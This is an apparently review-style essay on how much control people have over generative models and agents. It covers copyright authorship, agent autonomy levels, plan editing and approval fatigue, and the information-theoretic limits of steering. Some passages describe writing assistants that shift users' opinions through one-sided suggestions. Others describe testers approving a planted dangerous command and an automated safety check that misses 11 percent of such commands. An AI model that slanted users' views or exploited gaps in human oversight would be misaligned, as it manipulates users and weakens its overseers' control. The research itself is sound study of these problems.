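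Half of the participants had a model trained on their own writing, and the rest only believed they did. The training made no detectable difference to how much ownership or control they felt, so a text can evidently resemble someone's style without feeling like their own work.

### What the Copyright Office asks

Authorship under copyright law does not depend on how the user feels. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office set out a standard under which prompts alone are not enough for authorship. By that standard, someone who picks one of three finished postcards is not the author of its text, even if she signs it. Someone who changes 30 words chose those words, but whether that is enough for authorship would depend on what they contribute.

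The participants' sense of control matched the Office's reasoning more closely than their signatures did. They felt more in control when they edited a text, but choosing a text made them feel no more in control than receiving one.

The steerability experiments only partly support the Copyright Office's comparison of repeated prompting to rolling dice, since people who revised their own prompts got better results than blind rewriting did. How much influence is enough is still a legal question, which experiments can't settle.

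Jason Allen's court challenge to the Office's approach was still pending in July 2026. Unless a court rules otherwise, applicants will not satisfy the Office's test just by writing many prompts.

### When the model changes the goal

A model can influence what a user wants as well as whether she gets it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant configured to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions in the posts, judging by the ratings of 500 independent readers, and shifted the writers' own answers in a survey afterward.

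A follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, reports the same kind of shift in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (2026). Neither warning participants about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterward reduced the shift.

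Participants in these experiments could ignore any suggestion. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation of how their views could still change. Writers in that study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw.

An assistant could slant a writer's post through its choice of suggestions, even if she accepts only arguments she agrees with. Suppose she agrees with 60 percent of the arguments on each side of a question, and the assistant suggests 20. If it suggests ten for and ten against, she accepts six of each and writes a balanced post. If it suggests 15 for and five against, she accepts nine for and three against, and her post is three to one in favor. She rejects eight suggestions in both cases, and a record of her decisions would show the same amount of control over each suggestion.

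An assistant that changes its user's goal is a problem for any measure that takes that goal as given. If the assistant moves a writer's opinion toward what it tends to write, the text will fit her opinion better, and her steerability gap will appear to shrink even though she is no better at steering. Comparing the text with an opinion she wrote down before she began would reveal the shift.

Being persuaded by a newspaper or a friend isn't normally considered a loss of control, but these assistants' arguments arrive as a continuation of the writer's own sentence, so she may not notice that anyone is arguing with her. Mor Naaman, who worked on both experiments, told Science News that few people realize it is happening. But the researchers deliberately made these assistants one-sided, and an ordinary assistant may have weaker or less consistent leanings. *Reactive Writers* cautions that its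 findings on persuasion may depend on this one-sidedness and describes its evidence as not strictly causal.

### Whether the feeling is worth having by itself

An illusion of control that makes people happier might seem harmless or even kind. Hsu and colleagues mention video games in which power-ups that did nothing made players feel more immersed. A player who wants an exciting evening loses nothing, because the feeling is part of what she came for and no later decision depends on whether the power-up worked.

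Most people use a generative model to get a result, and they act on how much control they believe they have. People who believe they have control tend to keep trying when a task gets difficult, which helps if success is possible. But if the model cannot produce the poster the volunteer wants, the same belief keeps her rewriting prompts all evening when she would do better to change tools. It may also lead her to blame her own wording, as people blamed themselves for the results of the fake slider.

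False confidence can also expose people to harm. Facebook once offered a setting that appeared to limit sharing of personal data to friends, but Facebook still passed the data to outside apps those friends used. The company later paid $5 billion in a settlement. Hsu and colleagues also cite evidence that people share more information when they have finer control over who receives it. A fake or misleading setting could therefore leave users worse off than no setting, because without one they would have been more careful.

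The best argument for giving people an illusion of control comes from the supervision of automated systems. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, note that such illusions are common in work with these systems, and that their ethical drawbacks have to be weighed against the benefit of keeping operators engaged. People monitor events more closely when they feel responsible for them. A pilot who feels that she is flying the aircraft may keep better track of it, and so avoid losing situation awareness, which can slow a takeover from the automation.

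But this argument depends on the pilot having real control in an emergency. An illusion of control during routine flight is worthwhile only if it keeps her engaged and able to take over. Designers may also be able to keep her engaged without deceiving her. Vantrepotte and colleagues cite an experiment in which operators received advance notice of a system's actions. This increased their sense of agency and improved their performance.

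## Control over agents that carry out many steps

When a choir volunteer asks a model for a poster, she can see most of its decisions in the picture. If she asks an agent to book the choir's trip to a festival in Vienna, it has to decide which websites to search, how far is too far to walk, whether the singers will share rooms and which tickets to buy. The finished itinerary shows the agent's choices but few of the alternatives.

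The number of choices matters even when the agent is good at each one. If the volunteer would agree with any single choice 95 percent of the time, and the choices are independent, she will agree with every choice in a ten-choice task about 60 percent of the time, and in a fifty-choice task about 8 percent of the time. Most of the choices she dislikes will be too small to matter, but she still has to find the ones that matter.

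When an agent carries out many steps, the user's work shifts from giving directions to checking what the agent has done. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes this division of labor in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. A language model classified the decisions in each session. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to build it. Each prompt set off about ten actions on average.

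*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared two products from the AI search company Perplexity, a search tool and an agent. In sessions that began with nearly identical requests, the agent worked on its own for 26 minutes and the search tool for 33 seconds. With the agent, users' follow-up messages shifted toward checking and extending the result.

Requests to the agent also bundled several connected tasks, or involved work outside the user's own occupation, more often than requests to the search tool did. Half of them asked for something new, such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides, compared with 26 percent of search requests, according to a summary by the usability expert Jakob Nielsen (2026) in *UX Roundup*. Three of the study's four authors work for Perplexity, as PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* points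 out, and the study covers no competing product. If the pattern is general, it makes the agent's work harder to review, because people are delegating tasks in fields they know less well.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the role each leaves to the user. The table applies the paper's five roles to the choir's trip.

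| User's role | How the trip gets booked | Controls the role needs |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | She plans the trip and searches for hotels herself. The agent compares two fares when she asks. | She manages the plan, and the agent acts only on request or after approval |
| Collaborator | They draft a plan together. She takes the hotel and the agent takes the trains, and she can take over its part at any time. | A way to hand work over in both directions, and a shared view of progress |
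| Consultant | The agent plans and searches. It asks whether the singers would prefer a cheaper hotel or a shorter walk. | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
| Approver | The agent chooses the trains and the hotel, then stops before it pays. | Requests for approval of consequential actions, and conditions she can set herself |
| Observer | The agent books and pays for everything while she reads its log. | An emergency off switch |

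Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. An agent that could book a whole trip alone can still consult the user about the hotel. Existing products support this argument. For example, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalog of commercial agents, places Claude Code anywhere from the first to the fourth level of autonomy, depending on the mode the user selects.

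The volunteer may also want different roles for different parts of the trip, such as collaborator for the hotel and approver for the payment. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, notes that current agents give users no visual or interactive way to assign roles this way.

The roles describe how a user can intervene, but intervening may not help. For example, if an agent has already bought 24 train tickets, switching it off doesn't reverse the purchases.

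### Editing the plan

Many agents write a plan before they start, and some let the user change it. Editing the plan seems an efficient way to control the agent, because correcting one line can prevent many wrong actions.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested user control over agents with 248 people recruited online. Each person worked with an agent on six simulated tasks, including paying a credit card bill, booking a flight and planning a trip to Japan. Some participants could edit the agent's plans, some could control its individual steps, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much weaker than current models. Three of its plans had flaws and three were correct.

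Editing slightly improved one of the flawed plans but lowered the average quality across all six, mostly because people damaged plans that were already correct. In a task about setting alarms, 92 percent of outcomes were correct without editing and 78 percent with it. People were also poor at recognizing bad plans. Among those who could not edit, at least 79 percent said they trusted each flawed plan to produce the right result.

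However, the researchers had decided the right result for each task in advance, so an edit could help only if the plan contained an error. Many real edits express a preference, and an experiment with one right answer per task can't measure their value. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of the same name, an agent that browses the web and shows its plan first. Twelve people used it for tasks such as ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium tickets, and seven of them edited plans to include their own preferences. Three participants were disappointed that the agent had not followed their changes.

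Another weakness of plans is that the user approves them before anyone knows what the agent will find. The volunteer may approve "book a hotel near the concert hall" and then learn that every such hotel is full. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent for scientists that lets them revise the plan after some steps have run and assign each step to themselves or to the agent. In a lab study with 16 researchers, the agent gave participants more control than a chat program did and was no harder to use. Another seven researchers used it in their own work for a week and valued being able to divide the steps explicitly.

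### Approving each step

In He and colleagues' experiment, participants who controlled individual steps could approve an action, give written feedback on it or specify a different one. They specified a different action 445 times and gave written feedback 254 times, so they apparently found it easier to replace a wrong action than to explain what was wrong with it.

Step control clearly helped with the trip to Japan, where the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. The share of correct outcomes rose from about 5 percent to about 23 percent when people could step in. Step control made no detectable difference on the flight booking, which the agent usually got right alone. Across all six tasks, 54 percent of outcomes were correct when people controlled neither the plan nor the steps, and 56 percent were correct when they controlled both. Controlling both was also more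 demanding.

Commercial agents ask for approval far more often than in this experiment. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission to take actions such as running a command. Anthropic calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

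Users who approve 97 percent of commands aren't necessarily inattentive. If only one command in a hundred is objectionable, a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 99 percent. A better test is whether people notice a bad command. Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid software testers, replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it.

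The share of testers who refused the dangerous command fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The decline looks like fatigue, although some of it could reflect differences between testers with long and short sessions. But fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved the command, because about 83 percent approved it even early in a session. They may not have read or understood it, or may not have cared what happened to code that wasn't theirs.

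### Interrupting the work

Users can also let an agent run and stop it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people move toward this style with experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 percent. The share of turns they interrupted also rose, from 5 percent to about 9 percent. (A turn is everything the agent does between one prompt and the next.)

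Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, emphasizing that these users don't intervene much more often. In a typical session of four turns, the increase would raise the chance of at least one interruption from about 19 percent to 31 percent, if interruptions are independent. That is a real change, but experienced users may also give the agent longer tasks, which leave more time for something to go wrong. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start.

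Users most often interrupted the agent to correct it or supply technical context it lacked (32 percent of cases). In 17 percent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns, depending on how they were working. More often, they waited until it had finished and then asked for a correction. Waiting is reasonable when software can restore the earlier version of a file, but it is a poor strategy when the agent's actions are hard to undo, such as buying train tickets.

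Interrupting an agent also requires the user to watch it, but people delegate tasks partly so that they can do something else. One participant in the *Magentic-UI* study said that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". Participants paused the agent or took over its browser to fix errors, such as when it chose Monday prices after they had asked for a weekend. But they often noticed an error only after the agent had moved on. Four participants wanted to return to an earlier step, change it and rerun the task from there. This would give users who look away some of the control they would have had by watching.

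### Reviewing the result

People vary greatly in how closely they review an agent's finished work. One *Magentic-UI* participant read the code and every screenshot, while another glanced at the results as they appeared. Some noticed problems and accepted the results anyway. One received five of six recipes and decided that was "probably good enough". Another said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent had taken aquarium prices from an unofficial website.

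The first decision may have been sensible, since a sixth recipe might not be worth another minute's work. The second is riskier because the participant didn't know whether the prices were right, but both would look the same in a record of accepted results.

In He and colleagues' experiment, editing the agent's plan or controlling its steps did not detectably improve participants' ability to judge the result. Only 28 to 42 percent of participants, depending on the group, correctly judged whether the agent had got the trip to Japan right. Most of the others trusted a wrong result.

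User satisfaction is weak evidence that people have reviewed an agent's work effectively. Yang and colleagues report that users were dissatisfied with 55 percent fewer requests when they used Perplexity's agent instead of its search tool. The agent may well have done better work, but users also don't complain about errors they overlook. Some failures aren't even visible in the result. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "agentic delegation failures" for cases in which an agent doesn't behave as the user expected, even if it completes the task. For example, a volunteer booking a hotel for a group of singers might get exactly the one she wanted and never learn that the agent gave every singer's home address to a booking site.

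Knowledge of the subject seems to help. In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, tests or other hard evidence confirmed success in 15 percent of novices' sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people with at least intermediate knowledge. The comparison adjusts for the kind and value of the work. But a language model rated people's knowledge partly by whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them, so the ratings may reflect how well a session was going.

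### The argument that oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents undermine the human supervision they depend on. They give three main reasons: agents produce more than people can review, approval becomes routine, and long use weakens the skills that reviewing requires. They conclude that overseeing agents makes people worse at oversight.

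The first premise is true if reviewing means reading everything. Claude Code writes an average of 2,400 words per turn, which would take about ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Comparing an average with a median is inexact, but the gap between reading time and turn length is large.

People rarely need to read everything, though. The volunteer can check the dates, the number of beds and the total price in a minute, and a programmer can run tests. The premise is strongest for errors that such checks can't find. For example, the volunteer would have to repeat much of the agent's search to know whether it missed a better hotel.

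There is good evidence for the second premise, but Mitchell and colleagues describe attention that declines as requests accumulate, whereas most of the testers missed the dangerous command before they had seen many requests. Whether people approve routinely also depends on what they are approving. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of its requests for single permissions. Plans probably give users more to object to, but the difference at least shows that they don't approve everything.

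The third premise has the least direct support. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on skill loss among users of other automated systems, a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and programmers' accounts of feeling distant from their code. This evidence fits Bainbridge's older argument about operators who lose practice, but none of it measures whether people who supervise agents for months become worse at finding the agents' errors. The rise in interruptions among experienced users doesn't answer this question either, because someone can interrupt often and still miss the important mistakes. A direct test would measure how well people find errors without help before and after six months of using an agent, and compare them with people who had not used one. Beginners such as the volunteer have little skill to lose, but an agent may keep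 them from acquiring it.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could reinforce itself, because companies use people's approvals to evaluate and train their systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training could favor confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next review more superficial. They present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it in a working product.

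They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The point about actions is fair, but rapid improvement could also help users, because a better agent makes fewer mistakes for them to catch. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but point out that people seldom study explanations closely and that the explanations can be wrong.

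Their remedies include asking users to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, planting errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention, and having people regularly do the work without AI. An employer could introduce all of these, but someone booking a trip at home has no one to rotate shifts with and would probably turn off a program that planted errors in her itinerary.

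### Fewer checks in better places

The opposing view is that constant checks waste the attention that a few important ones need. Anthropic writes that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", which doesn't require approving every action. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and recommend grouping related actions into one review and leaving checks that need no judgment to software.

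In August 2026 Anthropic began to make "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a second program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It stopped 89 percent of the dangerous commands in an experiment with 1,053 testers. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it misses the other 11 percent.

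The comparison comes from a company that benefits when its agent works longer without stopping. The catch rate also means little without a false alarm rate, because a program that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, found that about 10 percent of its sessions included a block, which suggests the program is selective.

Auto mode protects users from damage, which is only part of control. There is no safety reason for the program to block a hotel booking just because the hotel is too far from the concert hall. The user has to notice a problem like this unless the agent asks about the choice first.

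An agent may not need to ask many questions if it chooses them well. *Magentic-UI* reports a test in which a language model played the user and had extra information about each task. The agent completed 51.9 percent of tasks with this simulated user and 30.3 percent alone, although it asked for help in only 10 percent of them. This gain overstates the value of asking, because the simulated user also commented on plans and supplied the final answer itself in 18 percent of tasks. If all those answers were right, they would account for most of the improvement.

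A person who runs several agents also has to divide their attention among the agents' questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which an agent can work on other parts of its task while it waits for an answer. Having more of this other work can lead the agent to ask sooner, which increases the demands on the person. Two *Magentic-UI* participants preferred to get several questions at once, for this or a similar reason.

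If the testers' results are a guide, cutting 50 requests to a handful would raise the chance of catching a dangerous command from about 5 percent to only about 17 percent. The remaining checks also have to concern something the user can judge. The volunteer can evaluate "Pay €4,320 for 12 twin rooms, June 12 to 14, no refunds" much more easily than "submit form".

The people who used *Magentic-UI* made a similar distinction. They wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, but half of them saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. These preferences match Horvitz's rule for when software should ask, since a mistaken payment does much more harm than a mistaken item in a cart. Four participants also wanted an option besides yes and no.

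Users who can choose which actions need their approval don't always choose carefully. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything, so the users who wrote them went from constant checks to hardly any.

Outside coding products, a lack of checks may be the more common problem. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 publicly shared templates for n8n, a service that lets people connect language models to email, databases and other software. Steps that wait for a person's approval were relatively uncommon. People may add approvals when they adapt the templates, but those who use them unchanged will often have no chance to stop an action before it happens.

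## Whether more generative power means less control

An agent that books a whole trip leaves its user a smaller share of the decisions than a search tool that lists hotels. More power could reduce users' control over any generative model in a similar way. A more powerful model can produce more outputs, so users need to give more information to specify one. Because they can give only a limited amount, the model or chance decides more of the result.

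### The argument in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each answer halves the remaining options, so picking one of $N$ equally likely outputs takes $\log_2 N$ bits. If an image generator can produce $2^{40}$ posters, about a trillion, picking one takes 40 bits.

A user who chooses one of three pictures supplies at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. Four rounds, the number in the image-steering experiment by Vafa and colleagues, supply at most 6.3 bits. Supplying 40 bits would take 26 rounds. After four rounds, about 14 billion of the trillion posters would still fit the user's choices, and the model's defaults and the random seed would determine which one she got.

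Engineers have reasoned this way before. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* treats control as getting, processing and applying information, and restates the classical definition of controllability in those terms.

But the amount of information a user must supply grows slowly. A model with a million times as many possible outputs requires only about 20 more bits. A word chosen from 1,024 equally likely words supplies 10 bits, so two more words in the prompt could be enough.

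Users also rarely need one exact output. If a fraction $q$ of the outputs would satisfy the choir volunteer, she needs only $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. When one poster in 1,024 would satisfy her, she needs 10 bits, whether the model can produce a trillion posters or a million times that many. A wider range makes her task harder only if it lowers $q$, which happens when a smaller share of the new outputs than of the old ones would satisfy her.

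### Fewer seeds, easier steering

Vafa and colleagues provide the most direct experimental support for the claim, by making a model less powerful. They restricted Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, which normally draws on about 4.3 billion seeds, to one, two or three. Participants again tried to copy a picture the model had made. With one seed, every attempt used the same seed as the goal image. With two, each attempt had an even chance of using it, and with three, presumably a one-in-three chance. In the unrestricted model, the chance was practically zero.

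To measure what each version could produce, Vafa and colleagues took 50 pictures from other image generators. A language model wrote slight variations of the prompt behind each picture, and the researchers ran these with the permitted seeds and kept the closest result. The versions with fewer seeds were easier to steer but could not match the 50 pictures as closely.

The experiment shows that the trade-off can occur, but under conditions that make it almost inevitable. Specifying one of 4.3 billion seeds takes 32 bits, and participants had no way of knowing which seed they needed. Restricting the model to a single seed meant they no longer had to find it. Adding a new drawing style to a model is different because users can ask for the style by name. The measure of range was also rough, since the researchers tried at most 30 combinations of prompt and seed for each picture, a tiny sample of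 what the unrestricted model can produce.

Comparisons between ordinary models don't show the same pattern. DALL-E 3 is more sophisticated than DALL-E 2, but people found it no harder to steer. Within a family of models, the larger ones were slightly easier to steer.

### Common and unusual wishes

The 40-bit figure assumes that every output is equally likely to be wanted, but people want some outputs far more often than others. Suppose half of all requests are for one of 1,024 popular posters, and the other half are spread evenly over the rest of the trillion. One bit can indicate whether a request is for a popular poster. A popular poster then takes 11 bits in total and any other takes 41, for an average of 26. A model that predicts people's wishes well therefore needs less information from most users and only slightly more from the others.

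The same method limits the extra information needed to reach an old output when a model's range widens. If a new version adds any number of outputs but still treats half of all requests as requests for the old ones, reaching an old output takes only one more bit than before.

Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, examine what good prediction does to people with unusual tastes. In their mathematical model, each user has a preferred value on one scale, such as the length of an abstract, and preferences follow a normal distribution. The AI knows the distribution but not the individual user's preference. She can send it a more or less precise message, and precision takes effort. The AI then returns a weighted average of her message and the population's average. With distances measured in standard deviations, she minimizes

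$v^2d^2 + v(1-v) + \dfrac{\lambda}{2}\ln\dfrac{1}{v}$

where $d$ is her distance from the average, $v$ is the weight the AI gives to the average, and $\lambda$ is the cost of communicating. The first two terms are the expected squared error of the output, and the last is the cost of her message. The table applies this formula with $\lambda = 1$, the value in the paper's own illustration.

| User's distance from the average | Bits she supplies | Average distance of her output | Expected squared error |
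|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.57 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 2.56 | 0.32 |

Users whose tastes are within 0.87 standard deviations of the average, about 61 percent of them, accept the default. Those just inside that boundary get the outputs furthest from what they want, because their tastes differ noticeably from the default but not enough to justify the effort of explaining them. As a result, outputs vary less than preferences do, even though every user has chosen sensibly.

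When communication takes a tenth of the effort ($\lambda = 0.1$), only about 34 percent of users accept the default, and the user at distance 1 gets an output that averages 0.95 instead of 0.50. The AI has the same information and can produce the same range of outputs as before, so the whole gain comes from easier steering. Castro and colleagues assume that people know exactly what they want and how the AI will respond, which makes steering look easier than it is.

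### Whether users can say only so much

The amount of information a user supplies also depends on the model. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, 1,893 people had at least ten tries to match a target image with DALL-E 2 or DALL-E 3, without knowing which model they were using. Those using DALL-E 3 got closer to the target by 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts 24 percent longer, with about the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words probably added description.

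When the researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3, they got about half of the total improvement. The other half came from the better prompts people wrote for the newer model, though the evidence for this is weaker (p = .024). Prompts written for DALL-E 3 gave no detectable benefit on DALL-E 2. The older model evidently could not use the extra information, so its users had little reason to provide it.

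A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge. Rewriting erased 58 percent of the newer model's advantage, because GPT-4 often added details or subtly changed the meaning. The disagreement between Ideogram and Google Cloud over prompt rewriting lacks this kind of measurement, although this one covers a 2023 system and a task that rewards exact copying. Adding a language model to the image generator made the system more powerful but gave users less control over it.

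Prompts may not keep getting longer as models improve. The paper includes a simple theory in which the quality of the result is $1 - e^{-\theta s x}$, where $\theta$ is the model's capability, $s$ the user's skill and $x$ her effort. If each unit of effort costs $k$, her best choice is

$x^* = \dfrac{1}{\theta s}\ln\dfrac{\theta s}{k}$

The paper concludes that a better model encourages more effort, but under its formula, effort rises with capability only until quality reaches about 63 percent of perfect, and then falls. With $s = 1$ and $k = 0.1$, raising capability from 0.2 to 0.27 increases effort from 3.47 to 3.68. Raising it to 1 reduces effort to 2.30 and raises quality to 90 percent. Under this theory, users of a very capable model would write less and still get closer to what they wanted.

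### Three kinds of power

A generative model's "power" can mean its range, the quality of its typical output, or the amount of work it does per instruction, and each affects users' control differently.

A wider range of outputs reduces users' control only when they can't steer the model away from the additions, as when they can only change the random seed. Better typical quality makes a user more likely to get something she likes from a short instruction, so it usually reduces the information she needs to give. It can cause trouble, though, if developers achieve it by making outputs more alike. When a model does more work per instruction, more decisions are left to it unless the instruction also becomes more detailed.

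### What training for preferred answers does

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. In a second stage, called post-training, they train it further on good answers and on judgments about which answers are better. Post-training turns the base model into a useful chatbot and is the clearest case of improving the typical output.

Post-training makes a model's responses to any one prompt more alike. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor,

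$B = e^{H/N}$

where $H$ is the entropy of the output, a measure of its unpredictability, and $N$ its length in tokens, which are words or parts of words. $B$ is the effective number of choices for the next token. In the Llama models they tested, post-training typically divided it by two to five. At the beginning of a response it sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2, or from about 3.6 bits per token to 0.3.

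A low branching factor doesn't by itself mean less control. It concerns variation that remains when the prompt stays the same, which the user did nothing to direct. A model that gave exactly one output for each prompt, and a different one for each different prompt, would have a branching factor of 1 and still respond to everything she typed. The information that a prompt $X$ conveys about an output $Y$ is

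$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$

or the total variety of outputs minus the variety left once the prompt is known. Post-training reduces the second term. The prompt loses influence only if the first term falls by more.

Less variation hurts people who steer by generating several versions and choosing one. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, had versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, answer each prompt 16 times. Across 15 tasks, the finished chat version kept 34 percent of the base model's variety in meaning, and the finished reasoning version 38 percent.

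An automatic judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. But the effective number of different stories among the 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, even though the wording became more varied. A user choosing among them could therefore supply about 1.4 bits of information instead of 2.8.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10 percent of the loss remained on one programming test. But 57 to 64 percent remained in mathematics and 83 percent on a test of following format instructions, so most of the loss in those two areas was variety among correct answers. Versions trained only by reinforcement learning kept 93 percent of the base model's variety on average. However, their stories were no better than the base model's, and they solved only 50 to 61 percent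 of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93 percent for the finished reasoning model.

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested how well examples steer a model's predictions. They gave models a task description and several examples, such as one person's earlier survey answers, and measured how accurately the models predicted the next answer. They compared the base and post-trained versions of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Post-training significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and increased it in 7, with no significant difference in nearly all the others. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, post-training produced 8 gains and 2 losses in 24 comparisons. The post-trained models could still use examples to perform a familiar kind of task, but they were worse at adjusting when the examples conflicted with what they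 would otherwise have predicted.

The result reversed when Sorensen and colleagues gave the models only a description of what they wanted. Less than 20 percent of the base models' outputs were valid, compared with over 70 percent for the post-trained models. Post-training had made these models easier to steer with instructions but harder to steer with examples.

Spectrum Tuning, an alternative to ordinary post-training, trains a base model on collections of answers from the same person or source, so that it learns to fit whatever examples it receives. Given only a description and 100 attempts, the ordinary post-trained versions of Gemma and Qwen produced five or six distinct valid answers on average, and Llama's produced 24. With Spectrum Tuning, the three models produced between 32 and 41. They also recovered the base models' ability to follow examples and occasionally exceeded it. Better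 training therefore removed part of the trade-off between generative power and control, but the tuned models did worse than ordinary post-trained models on general tests and followed instructions less precisely, often ignoring limits such as "in five words".

### More work from the same instruction

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, offer a way to calculate the user's share of a text. If $p(y)$ is the probability that a model would write text $y$ without a prompt, and $p(y \mid x)$ the probability with prompt $x$, the share is

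$\phi = \dfrac{\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)}{-\log p(y)}$

Suppose a text contains 1,000 bits of information if the prompt is unknown and 840 if it is known. The prompt then accounts for 160 bits, or 16 percent of the information. In two real conversations with ChatGPT, the prompt accounted for 93 percent when the user asked it to edit a text and 16 percent when the user asked for creative writing.

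A prompt of fixed length determines a smaller share of a longer text. If a nine-word title carries 60 bits of information, it supplies 10 percent of a 600-bit abstract but only 2.5 percent of a 2,400-bit news article. Similarly, a one-sentence instruction determines a smaller share of what an agent does when the agent takes fifty actions instead of ten.

The share tracks what people mean by contribution. Human judges agreed with its ranking in 96 percent of 1,500 pairs, although Xie and colleagues used only pairs whose shares differed by more than 0.1. They caution against equating the share with creativity, and it doesn't measure reach either. A volunteer who types only a title has a low share even if she gets exactly the program notes she had in mind. But she depends on the model to predict her wishes, much as operators of highly automated systems depend on the automation and do well until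 it fails.

### When the trade-off is forced

A steering mechanism that can distinguish only $M$ inputs can serve at most $M$ goals if each goal needs a different output. Four rounds of choosing among three pictures allow 81 sequences of choices. If users have 1,024 equally likely goals, at most 8 percent of users can reliably get what they want, however good the model is. Offering eight pictures per round would allow 4,096 sequences, which is enough in principle to cover all 1,024 goals.

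Today's tools are often far from such limits. A typed prompt can convey much more information than four choices among three pictures, yet in the experiment by Vafa and colleagues, people who chose pictures improved on their first image more often than people who rewrote their prompts. The prompt writers must have had enough bits available, but their words had too little predictable effect on the image. A better mechanism or a better model can improve that, though neither is guaranteed to solve the problem. *GenCtrl* reports that controllability is fragile and depends heavily on the experimental setting, and Chang and colleagues found that side effects persisted in larger models.

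Examples can reach goals that users can't describe. Rajendran (2026), in *The Steering Budget*, tries to calculate in advance when examples will be worth the trouble. He sorts a model's training data into categories and divides the variation in some property into two parts:

$\text{total variance} = \sum_b w_b v_b + \sum_b w_b (g_b - \bar g)^2$

Here $w_b$ is the share of the data in category $b$, $v_b$ is the variance within that category, $g_b$ is its average, and $\bar g$ is the overall average. A control that works within categories, such as a slider, can use only the first part. A set of examples can also use the second part, because it can change which categories the model draws from.

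Suppose two equally common families of crystals have average band gaps (a property that matters in semiconductors) of 1 and 7 electronvolts, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each. The variance is 0.25 within the families and 9 between them, so a slider, which adjusts crystals within a family, can act on less than 3 percent of the total. In Rajendran's tests on a crystal generator, selecting the right chemistries moved the target property several times further than the strongest slider he could build. A slider was enough for the brightness of images, which varies mostly within categories.

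The size of the advantage depends partly on how categories are defined. Narrower categories move variance from the first part to the second, and a user who types "magnesium oxide" changes category without giving any examples. Rajendran also measures shifts in a whole batch of outputs, while most users want a single output. His method is most useful for people who recognize what they want but can't name it, such as a film editor choosing among takes.

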